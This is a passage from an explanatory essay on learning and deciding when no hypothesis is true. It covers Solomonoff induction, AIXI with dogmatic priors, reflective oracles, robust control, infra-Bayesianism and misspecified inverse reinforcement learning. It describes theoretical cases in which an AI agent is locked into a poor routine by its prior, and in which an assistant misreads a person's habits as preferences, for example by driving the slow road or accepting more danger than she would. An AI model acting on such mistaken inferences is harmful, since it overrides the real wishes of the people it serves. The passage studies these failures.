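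Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can prevent the agent from ever settling on the true forecast, even after it has found the true hypothesis. This can happen in the silent version and in a hybrid of the two versions, where the agent takes the prior for each new hypothesis from a limited reserve. Tailor-made hypotheses need so little of the reserve that the limit doesn't prevent this. The agent does converge if it receives only finitely many new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that real investigators would probably stop looking once their hypotheses fitted well, but they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on this.

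Their solution is to give new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. The agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, and still takes its prior from a limited reserve of probability. This restores convergence, but Mercury's orbit would then not have counted in favour of general relativity at all. That seems too strict, since Einstein had no free number he could adjust to get 43 arcseconds, unlike someone who invents a hypothesis to match 100 flips.

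An agent could distinguish the two cases if its priors depended on how much information it takes to state a hypothesis. Specifying one sequence of 100 flips with ten tails takes about 47 bits (yes-or-no choices). If each extra bit halves the prior, those 47 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁴, which cancels the advantage of fitting the past perfectly.

### Every computable hypothesis at once

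In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described a prior of this kind that covers every hypothesis a computer can express. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose its program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program then has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*:

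$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here *U* is the computer, |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that merely add unread bits to a shorter one. A program can use further coin flips as a source of randomness, so the hypotheses include coins with any computable bias, coins that alternate, and coins that repeat heads, heads, tails. They also include programs that calculate planetary orbits from general relativity, so an agent with this prior would have had that hypothesis before Einstein proposed the theory.

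Suppose a program of *K* bits produces the true sequence, and the agent always guesses whichever digit it thinks more likely to come next. The prior gives the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. Whenever the agent guesses wrong, it had given the true digit at most a 50% chance, so each mistake cuts the probability it assigns to the sequence so far by at least half. That probability can never fall below $2^{-K}$, so the agent makes at most *K* mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

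The prior depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. But any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. As Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, changing the computer therefore changes the limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent doesn't need to assume the world is computable. Its total log loss stays within a fixed amount of any computable predictor's, whatever produces the data. But if the true process isn't among its hypotheses, this guarantee covers only its forecasts, not its beliefs about causes or unobserved quantities.

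### What a computable agent must leave out

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. Finding *M*(*x*) requires knowing which programs will ever print *x*, and no general method can tell whether a running program will print anything more. One can get closer to the right value by running more programs for longer, but can't know how close.

Every computable forecasting method, however clever, leaves out some computable hypothesis. For any computable rule that forecasts the next digit, one can write a program that runs the rule and then prints whichever digit the rule gave the lower probability. That program is itself a computable hypothesis, and the rule gives the wrong digit the higher probability every time. Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1963, and Sterkenburg and de Heide cite it as a reason why a Bayesian can't include every possible truth from the start, even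 in theory.

If an agent is part of the world it reasons about, a complete model of that world would include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as large as the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "embedded". They compare one difficulty these agents face to mapping a road that is still under construction. If the builders can see the map and want to prove it wrong, every map will be wrong, because the map affects where the road goes.

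An embedded agent may also know the right theory without knowing what it implies. In principle, it could have the correct laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe and still be unable to calculate most of what will happen. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for this, because applying it requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the evidence, which the agent may be unable to calculate. Garber's answer to the old-evidence problem also relies on agents not knowing everything their theories imply, since an agent that did couldn't have discovered in 1915 that one of its theories explained Mercury's orbit.

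Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent also lacks a correct hypothesis when it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates on each new proof. No computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so the agent's beliefs can swing wildly as it proves more. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and co-authors, instead requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's beliefs with bets that are quick to compute. Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the single prior with sets of probability distributions.

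### When a universal prior fixes behaviour

The choice of prior can trap even an agent with unlimited computing power. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an agent that acts, called AIXI. It has a prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that for almost any routine, some version of this prior makes AIXI follow it.

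Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pick any computable routine. The "dogmatic" prior works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary universal prior over environments.
2. It adds an environment that looks exactly the same as long as the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.
3. It gives the added environment, say, ten times as much weight as everything else together.

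While the agent follows the routine, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so the odds stay at ten to one. If the agent departed from the routine, it could expect a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so it will keep to the routine as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. A suitable dogmatic prior will keep it on a routine that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would be right half the time. The threat of losing later rewards works only because the agent cares about them. If it cared only about the next reward, it would learn to predict well.

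The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, including the true one, so the agent has a grain of truth. The agent also learns to predict the rewards of its own routine correctly, much like the central bank that never tries a fixed exchange rate. But because it chooses its actions, it can avoid the evidence that would change its beliefs, whereas an agent that only predicts a sequence sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so the evidence eventually outweighs its prior.

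Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator from an ordinary computer to the one that defines the prior wouldn't exclude a prior built around a simple routine. In the other direction, the dogmatic computer in the example needs only four extra bits to run ordinary programs. The agent can escape if it explores more than its beliefs justify, but some environments contain mistakes that it can't undo. Leike and Hutter note that one method guaranteed to succeed eventually requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging.

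### Agents that model each other

If an agent's environment contains other learning agents, its hypotheses have to cover their strategies. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which each player's prior gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability and each player acts optimally given its beliefs. They showed that the players learn to predict one another and that their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

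Small sets of strategies that meet this condition are easy to find, but adding a strategy can make them fail it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's prior includes the other's strategy. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set.

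A player might instead predict its opponent by simulating it. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation and neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. One can ask it whether a program will print 1 with a probability above some number *p*. The device answers yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability equals *p*, or if the program might never print anything, the device may answer at random.

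Letting the oracle answer at random prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would be false either way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently.

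Leike and colleagues consider all strategies that a program can carry out with access to such an oracle. An agent with a prior over this class has to compare the expected values of its actions, $V_a$ and $V_b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can construct a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_a-V_b+1}{2}$$

and ask whether this is above one half. It chooses *a* if the answer is yes and *b* if it is no. If the two actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but then the choice doesn't matter. The agent's best strategy therefore belongs to the class over which it has a prior, so agents of this kind can learn about one another.

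The 2016 paper concentrated on agents that don't know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say it didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. They also explain why two impossibility results don't apply. John Nachbar showed that no class of strategies can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once, including that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomised one might take. The oracle class doesn't satisfy this condition because it contains a strategy that differs from a different program in each round, and so at some point differs from every deterministic strategy in the class.

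Dean Foster and Peyton Young had found a different obstacle in games such as matching pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players must choose at random, but a player that maximises its expected payoff is willing to do so only if both sides look exactly equally good. Foster and Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs almost always break such ties, and the players fail to learn. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-numbered changes aren't possible in their class, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make ties exact. This answers the objection within the theory, but real players couldn't calculate expected payoffs with unlimited precision.

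A grain of truth is also not enough for players to reach equilibrium if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, which happens two thirds of the time, although it could win every round by always showing heads. Both players have dogmatic priors that lead them to think any change would be disastrous, so they continue forever. Leike and colleagues prove that players who use a form of Thompson sampling approach equilibrium, even in an unknown game, because they explore at random.

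All these results require the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles to any precision, but there is no way to know when the approximation is good enough.

### Agents that predict themselves

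In most of this work, an agent predicts everything except its own actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent predicts its own actions too. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain it, and it learns about its own behaviour the same way it learns about everything else. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents.

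Suppose an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better by 1. But if it has learned that the copy makes the same choice 90% of the time, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

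This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, recommends defection because it counts only an action's effects. The barometer agent made a harmful mistake when it treated its own intervention as an ordinary observation, because the needle's position no longer depended on the weather once the agent held it high. But the agent's choice remains linked to its copy's, because the same program produces both. Whether this makes cooperation rational is still disputed, but the agent's forecast of its copy's choice can be correct either way.

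Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior like Solomonoff's leads an agent to expect such similarities. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior favours it. They prove that, if the agents have a grain of truth, each will come close to acting optimally given its own beliefs about the universe and itself. These beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

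Meulemans and colleagues again provide the grain of truth by using reflective oracles and a prior that covers all computable universes. The agent can therefore have consistent beliefs about a world that contains it, but it still needs far more computing power than anything inside a computable universe could have.

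## Choosing actions when the model may be wrong

An agent that can't write down the true hypothesis may still be able to choose actions that turn out tolerably well, which is a different aim from improving its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the agents in standard theories of misspecified learning never consider that their model might be wrong. They say research is only now emerging on how an agent that does consider this should protect itself.

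*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple case where learning the best fit leads to bad decisions. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. Before each flip it can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays nothing. The hypothesis 0.4 fits better (its KL divergence is 0.081, compared with 0.311 for 0.9), so the agent becomes certain of it and always bets on tails. It expects to win 0.2 per flip but loses 0.2 on average. The worse-fitting hypothesis, 0.9, would have led it to bet on heads and win 0.2 on average.

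### Robust control

Hansen and Sargent (2001) applied to economic policy a method that control theorists had been developing since the 1970s. The agent has a model *q* but allows that the true process may be some other process *p* near it. If *u*(*a*, *Y*) is the payoff from action *a* when the outcome is *Y*, the agent values the action at

$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a,Y)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

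and picks the action with the highest value. It reasons as if an adversary chose the process to hurt it, but had to pay a penalty for moving away from the model. The number *λ* measures the agent's concern about misspecification. When *λ* is close to zero, the penalty is so high that the adversary keeps to the model, and the agent maximises its expected payoff as usual. When *λ* is very large, the adversary can choose the worst outcome that the model considers possible. (Many papers write *λ* for the inverse, so that a lower number means more concern.)

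Suppose the agent in Lanzani's example is already sure of 0.4 and is choosing between betting on tails and staying out. Staying out is worth 0 under every process.

| Concern *λ* | Adversary's chance of heads | Value of betting on tails | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40% | 0.20 | Bet |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 | Bet |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0 | Either |
| 1 | 83% | −0.27 | Stay out |

At *λ* = 0.405 the adversary happens to choose the coin's true chance of heads. The expected loss and the penalty are then both 0.2, so they cancel. The adversary is only a device for finding decisions that go badly if the model is slightly wrong, so the agent doesn't have to believe that one exists.

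### Several models, all of them doubtful

In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) asked which principles of choice lead to a rule of this kind. Their decision maker has a set of "structured" models, such as the rival climate models a government consults, and suspects that all of them are wrong. The decision maker also considers "unstructured" models, which are other probability distributions with no theory behind them.

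The decision maker starts with a ranking that puts one option above another only if its robust value is higher under every structured model. This often leaves two options unranked, so it needs a second ranking to make its choices. Two of the axioms connect them. Consistency requires the second ranking to follow the first whenever the first gives an answer. Caution requires it to prefer a sure result to an uncertain option unless the first ranking favours the uncertain one. With some further axioms, and with KL divergence as the measure of distance, the decision maker must value each action at

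$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a,Y)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of structured models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt" around it.

This separates doubt about which model is best from doubt about all of them. As *λ* approaches zero, the rule considers the worst case over the listed models alone, so an agent that follows it still assumes that one of them is right. With the hypotheses 0.9 and 0.4, the agent does not bet before seeing any flips, because betting on heads loses 0.2 on average if the probability of heads is 0.4, and betting on tails loses 0.8 on average if it is 0.9.

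An agent that fears misspecification also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose its only model is a fair coin and *λ* is 1. It values a unit bet on either heads or tails at −0.43. If it instead stakes half a unit on each, it is certain to break even, which it values at 0. An expected-utility maximiser would see no benefit in this hedge.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also describe a less cautious, Bayesian version, in which the agent averages its models' robust values, weighted by a prior. When no model is true, they say, the prior can be interpreted as the agent's probability that each model is the *best fit*. Barring ties, exactly one model fits best, so these probabilities can sum to 1. This interpretation answers Bernardo and Smith's complaint that probabilities for models make no sense outside the M-closed case. But it doesn't make Bayes' rule reliable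 at finding the best fit when two models are almost equally wrong.

### Concern that depends on the fit

No fixed *λ* works well for every coin. If *λ* is above 0.405, the agent stays out, which avoids a loss of 0.2 per flip when the true chance of heads is 60% but gives up a gain of 0.2 per flip forever when the chance is 40%, as its model assumes.

Lanzani's agent uses the Bayesian average and adjusts *λ* to its experience. After *t* observations it sets

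$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{highest likelihood in a much wider set of processes}}{\text{highest likelihood among the agent's models}}$$

where *c* is a positive constant. In the long run, *λ* approaches the smallest KL divergence among the agent's models divided by *c*. For the 60% coin this is 0.081/*c*, so the agent eventually stays out if *c* is below 0.2 and it also observes the flips on which it doesn't bet. For a 40% coin it approaches zero, so the agent bets on tails and wins.

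Lanzani proves that an agent can be both safe and consistent if one model fits best whatever the agent does, and if the models' predictions for different actions are suitably linked. An agent is safe if its average payoff doesn't fall below what it could have guaranteed against every outcome, and consistent if it does nearly as well as possible when its model is very nearly right. For any margin of error, some *c* achieves both. In some problems, no rule that reacts systematically faster or slower does so. However, the right *c* depends on the problem. With *c* = 0.3, for example, the coin agent's concern settles at 0.27, and the agent keeps betting and losing.

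Suppose the agent is misspecified and settles on one action. What it settles on depends on how harshly it judges its models:

- A lenient agent, which blames too much of the misfit on chance, ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.
- A demanding agent, which divides the log-likelihood gap by $\sqrt{t}$ instead of *t*, for example, ends up guarding against the worst outcome its models allow. Lanzani compares it to people who expect small samples to match long-run frequencies.
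- An agent that uses the rule above keeps a moderate concern, set by how badly its best model fits the results of its own action.

Lanzani applies this to taxes. A worker chooses an effort of 1 or 2 and earns that amount before tax. The average tax rate is 25% at the lower income and 50% at the higher one, with some random variation, and the higher effort has a cost of 0.4. After tax and this cost, the lower effort leaves him 0.75 on average and the higher one 0.6. He wrongly thinks that the rate is the same at every income. If he chooses the higher effort, he sees an average rate of 50%, concludes that the lower effort would leave him only 0.5, and keeps choosing the higher one.

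Suppose his model also assumes twice the true variance, so that it fits imperfectly. With *c* = 0.5, his concern settles at about 0.19. High effort exposes him to more of the variation in tax rates, and his robust values are −0.17 for high effort and 0.31 for low effort. He cuts his effort, which happens to be the right choice, and keeps it low even though his tax bills are then lower.

Lanzani cites a 2020 study in which Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky found that about 40% of people held beliefs like this worker's. Fewer people acted on those beliefs, as the theory predicts. Lanzani also sees signs of the mechanism in the experiment on base rates by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel. The participants' answers stayed between what their wrong model implied and a 50-50 guess, as if they had kept the model but relied on it less.

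The worker stops working too hard only because he is wrong about the variance. If he had it right, his model would predict his tax bills perfectly at either effort, his concern would fall to zero, and he would keep working too hard. The rule doesn't protect the overconfident artist either, because he also predicts his sales perfectly. Lanzani proves that if a model correctly predicts the results of the action an agent settles on, the action is a self-confirming equilibrium, as it would be without any concern.

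Caution can also make a mistake worse. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer ignores selection and therefore bids too little. When he notices that his model fits badly, he becomes more inclined to bid nothing, because that is the safe option.

Some agents never settle on one action. Lanzani describes a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. Its model leaves out the fact that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy the model fits the data well, so the bank becomes less concerned that its model is wrong and tries the aggressive policy. The fit then worsens, the concern rises, and the bank switches back. If *c* is small enough, no single policy is stable. In the long run the bank is nearly indifferent between the two policies, so it has little reason to break the cycle.

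### Infra-Bayesianism

Robust control starts with a complete model and protects against departures from it, whereas infra-Bayesianism starts with deliberately incomplete hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, introduced the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to deal with priors that lack a grain of truth.

For example, suppose an agent can bet on each of a series of coin flips or decline to bet. It wins 1.1 if it bets correctly and loses 1 if it bets incorrectly. The even-numbered flips are independent and land heads 80% of the time. An opponent who can predict the agent's bets controls the odd-numbered flips and makes each one go against the agent.

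A Bayesian agent that assumes a fixed chance of heads for each kind of flip learns the 80% chance correctly. On the odd flips, it bets on whichever side has come up more often, and the coin lands on the other side. This keeps the numbers of heads and tails nearly equal, so the agent keeps estimating a chance of about 50%. It expects to win at least 0.05 on each of these bets but loses 1 every time. Over each pair of flips, it expects to win at least 0.73 but loses 0.32 on average.

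An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. One such set contains every process in which the even flips are independent with an 80% chance of heads, whatever happens on the odd flips. This hypothesis is true because the set contains the true process. Any hypothesis that gives the odd flips a fixed chance of heads is false. A complete hypothesis in which the flips respond to the agent's bets would also be true, but the agent would need to have thought of it beforehand.

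If *H* is the set, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[u]$$

The opponent could make any bet on an odd flip certain to lose, so the agent declines those bets. On the even flips it bets on heads, which earns 0.68 on average whatever the opponent does. The agent can also have a prior over several sets of distributions, in which case it weights each set's worst-case value by that set's prior probability. If every set contains only one distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

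The agent can't learn just by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set, because it would then abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent hears that it isn't yellow and wins 1 if it correctly guesses red or black. If the agent plans to guess black, it wins with probability 2/3, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. If it plans to guess red, its probability of winning could be as low as 1/3. An agent that compares worst cases therefore plans to guess black. But once it hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution, guessing black has no chance of winning in the worst case, where the urn has no black balls, while guessing red still has a chance of at least 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

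To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel's agent stores an extra number with each distribution: the payoff it expected from possibilities that the evidence has since ruled out. In the urn example, distributions with few black balls have many yellow ones, so their stored payoff is large. With that payoff included, guessing black is still worth 2/3 in every case. The agent therefore keeps to its plan, although its choice now depends on a prize it can no longer win.

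### The first infra-Bayesian learning agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. When given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In one test, the agent chose between two slot machines whose chances of paying 1 could change before every pull. The first machine's chance was between 30% and 70%, and the second's was between 40% and 80%. The agent always chose the second machine, whose expected payoff per pull could be at most 0.3 below the first's, while the first's could be as much as 0.5 below the second's. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

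The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. An open box always contains 1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

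In the most informative test, the agent chose between two machines that paid 1 with chances of 70% and 30%, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid more often could also lose the agent 1,000. The reported losses imply that this happened on 1% of pulls and that each run had 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead prepared for the worse case. The table shows how often the catastrophic loss occurred and the median regret, which is the expected payoff lost compared with the best policy for that world.

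| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling with a 1% prior on risky | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian with the bad prior kept pulling the dangerous machine because, before a catastrophe happened, it saw almost no evidence that the world was risky. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent used the worse machine nearly every time, so it earned about 30 per run when it could have earned 70.

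These results show that the agent is protected against a badly chosen probability. They don't cover the case where the true hypothesis is missing, because every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. The Bayesian agent needed only a better prior. If it had put the chance of a risky world above about 4%, it would have avoided the machine that paid more often once it knew which one that was.

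### How much caution, and against what

Lanzani's rule makes the agent less concerned about misspecification when its model fits well, which is meant to avoid unnecessary caution. That wouldn't help with the slot machines, because a risky world looks like a safe one until the first catastrophe. The agent has to decide in advance how much reward to give up for protection.

The agent also has to decide how far from its model to look. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision. The right *λ* also depends on the stakes. If the coin bets were twice as large, the agent would stay out at half the previous *λ*.

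Lanzani describes a line of work, beginning in 2003, that sets the agent's level of concern about misspecification by how easily a statistical test could tell the adversary's process from the model. If the model says 40% heads and the adversary chooses 60%, the best test gives the wrong answer about 19% of the time after 20 flips, but only 2% after 100. So fearing a 60% coin is reasonable after 20 flips but seems excessive after 100, unless the coin's bias can change.

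Another approach is for the agent to guard against only some kinds of error. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) does this by restricting how some averages of the data may depart from the model. It identifies cases in which the maximum-likelihood estimate remains optimal, so concern about misspecification doesn't always change the best action.

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, object that worst-case methods require someone to specify the set of processes and don't by themselves determine how that set should change with new information. They construct the set from a Bayesian posterior, so it shrinks as the agent learns. But a posterior can also shrink around a wrong answer, and they handle misspecification separately with a KL adjustment.

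Planning ahead is still difficult for most of these agents. Lanzani's agent considers only the present period, and he notes that the most direct extension to longer horizons would lead it to make plans and then break them. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues avoid this problem in their main example by having an investor commit to a complete plan at the start. The infra-Bayesian update is designed to solve it, but Aryal and colleagues have tested the update only on choices that don't affect later ones.

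Computation is easier for robust control than its definition suggests. With a single model, the minimum over all processes equals

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-\lambda u(a,Y)}\right]$$

so the agent needs only an average under its own model. Infra-Bayesian agents have to keep track of whole sets. Aryal and colleagues store only the extreme points of each set, which determine every worst case, but their method has so far handled only small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes. The regret they report also still grows in proportion to the number of choices.

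### Can the wider set leave out the truth?

A set of distributions can also exclude the true process. If the even flips landed heads only 40% of the time, the 80% hypothesis would be false, and an agent that relied on it would lose 0.16 on each even flip instead of earning 0.68. In robust control, the KL divergence is infinite for any process that can produce an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, so the agent never prepares for such outcomes. In both theories, the agent also takes its variables and possible actions for granted, so it is still working within a framework.

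Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that it requires much less than ordinary Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that is right about everything it observes, which Aryal and colleagues consider implausible for an agent that is part of the world it models. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a set of distributions that contains the true one, and it can make that set as large as it likes. It could assume only that the even flips land heads at least 60% of the time, which would still guarantee 0.26 per flip. The set of all distributions over its observations is certain to contain the true one, but it guarantees only the worst possible payoff. The agent can reduce the risk of being wrong by accepting a weaker guarantee, which seems an advantage over a prior that has to be exact.

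Lanzani considers the same objection to his own rule, which compares the agent's models with a wider set. He shows that if all the agent's models are wrong, the wider set needs only a model that fits better than they do, not the true one. Suppose the agent with the hypotheses 0.9 and 0.4 compares them with 0.5 and never considers 0.6. The gap in fit is 0.061 instead of 0.081, and the agent still learns to stay out if *c* is below 0.15. If the wider set contains nothing that fits better than 0.4, the agent's concern falls to zero and it keeps losing 0.2 per flip.

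## Artificial agents with wrong models of people and feedback

The agents in earlier sections knew what they wanted and were wrong only about the world. A machine that helps a person may also have to learn what that person wants. It can't observe preferences, so it has to infer them from what the person does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour.

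The machine needs a behavioural model, which gives the probability of each choice under each possible set of preferences and serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) name three common models, all much simpler than real people. The first assumes that people always choose the best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where *Q* is the action's value to them and a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. The third assumes that they trade off reward against keeping their behaviour random.

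### A habit read as a preference

Suppose a woman's office has moved, and the motorway is now the faster route. She wants to get there quickly, but out of habit she takes the old road eight days out of ten. A machine that will soon drive for her assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with *β* = 1. It considers two hypotheses: that the motorway is worth one unit more to her than the old road, or one unit less.

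Under either hypothesis, she should take her preferred route 73% of the time. Each day on the old road therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers it by *e*, or about 2.7, and each day on the motorway divides them by *e*. After ten days the odds are $e^6$, about 400 to 1, in favour of the old road. When the machine takes over, it uses the old road every day, so she no longer gets the two fast journeys in ten that she used to make.

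A machine that allows for habit still can't tell which road she prefers. She could have no habit and value the old road 1.39 units more, or she could value the motorway one unit more but take the old road out of habit on 73% of days. Both explanations predict that she takes the old road 80% of the time, so no record of these journeys can separate them. The machine would need other evidence, such as her choices on a trip for which she has no habit.

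Steinhardt and Evans described errors of this kind in 2017. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a machine that assumes she knew it was closed may conclude that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his password, the machine may conclude that he likes resetting it.

In the main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. A machine that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes is very confident after six days that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does it, the machine attributes her whole record to random mistakes, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A machine that also considers that Alice may give too much weight to immediate effort never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

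A model can predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model that has her goal right but makes small errors about how she pursues it could easily do worse, so choosing between them by accuracy would favour the one that is wrong about her values.

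### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the behavioural model matter. Let *f*(*R*) be the behaviour that the machine's model predicts for a person with reward function *R*, and *g*(*R*) the person's real behaviour. If the true reward function is *R*\*, then with unlimited data the machine learns some $R_H$ for which

$$f(R_H)=g(R^*)$$

The error is harmless if $R_H$ ranks all possible ways of acting in the same order as *R*\*. Suppose the machine's model would recover this ranking if it were correct, and could produce any behaviour the person shows. Then the machine learns the right ranking exactly when the person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward function with the same ranking as the true one.

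They also prove that two reward functions have the same ranking only if one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number,
- adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back when the person leaves, with an adjustment for discounting,
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average.

A wrong *β* is harmless by this test. If the driver's true *β* is 2 and the machine assumes 1, she behaves as the model predicts for someone whose rewards are all twice as large. Her habit is harmful because it makes her behave like someone with the opposite preference.

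*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose the driver thinks a dangerous manoeuvre is 20 units worse than waiting. Under the machine's model with *β* = 1, she would choose it about once in 500 million times. But because her attention sometimes lapses, she makes it 1% of the time. The model is nearly right about her behaviour, but the machine infers a difference of only 4.6 units. It would therefore accept more than four times as much danger as she would to save the same amount of time.

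A machine with a correct model of a person's behaviour may still be unsure of the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if the person's action is among the best for both the true goal and another goal, seeing it can't make the machine certain of the true one, however rational the person is. Suppose the action is the only best one for the true goal but one of two for the other, and a person with the other goal would be equally likely to take either. If the machine starts at even odds, it will give the true goal a probability of two thirds after seeing the action.

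### Why a machine would accept correction

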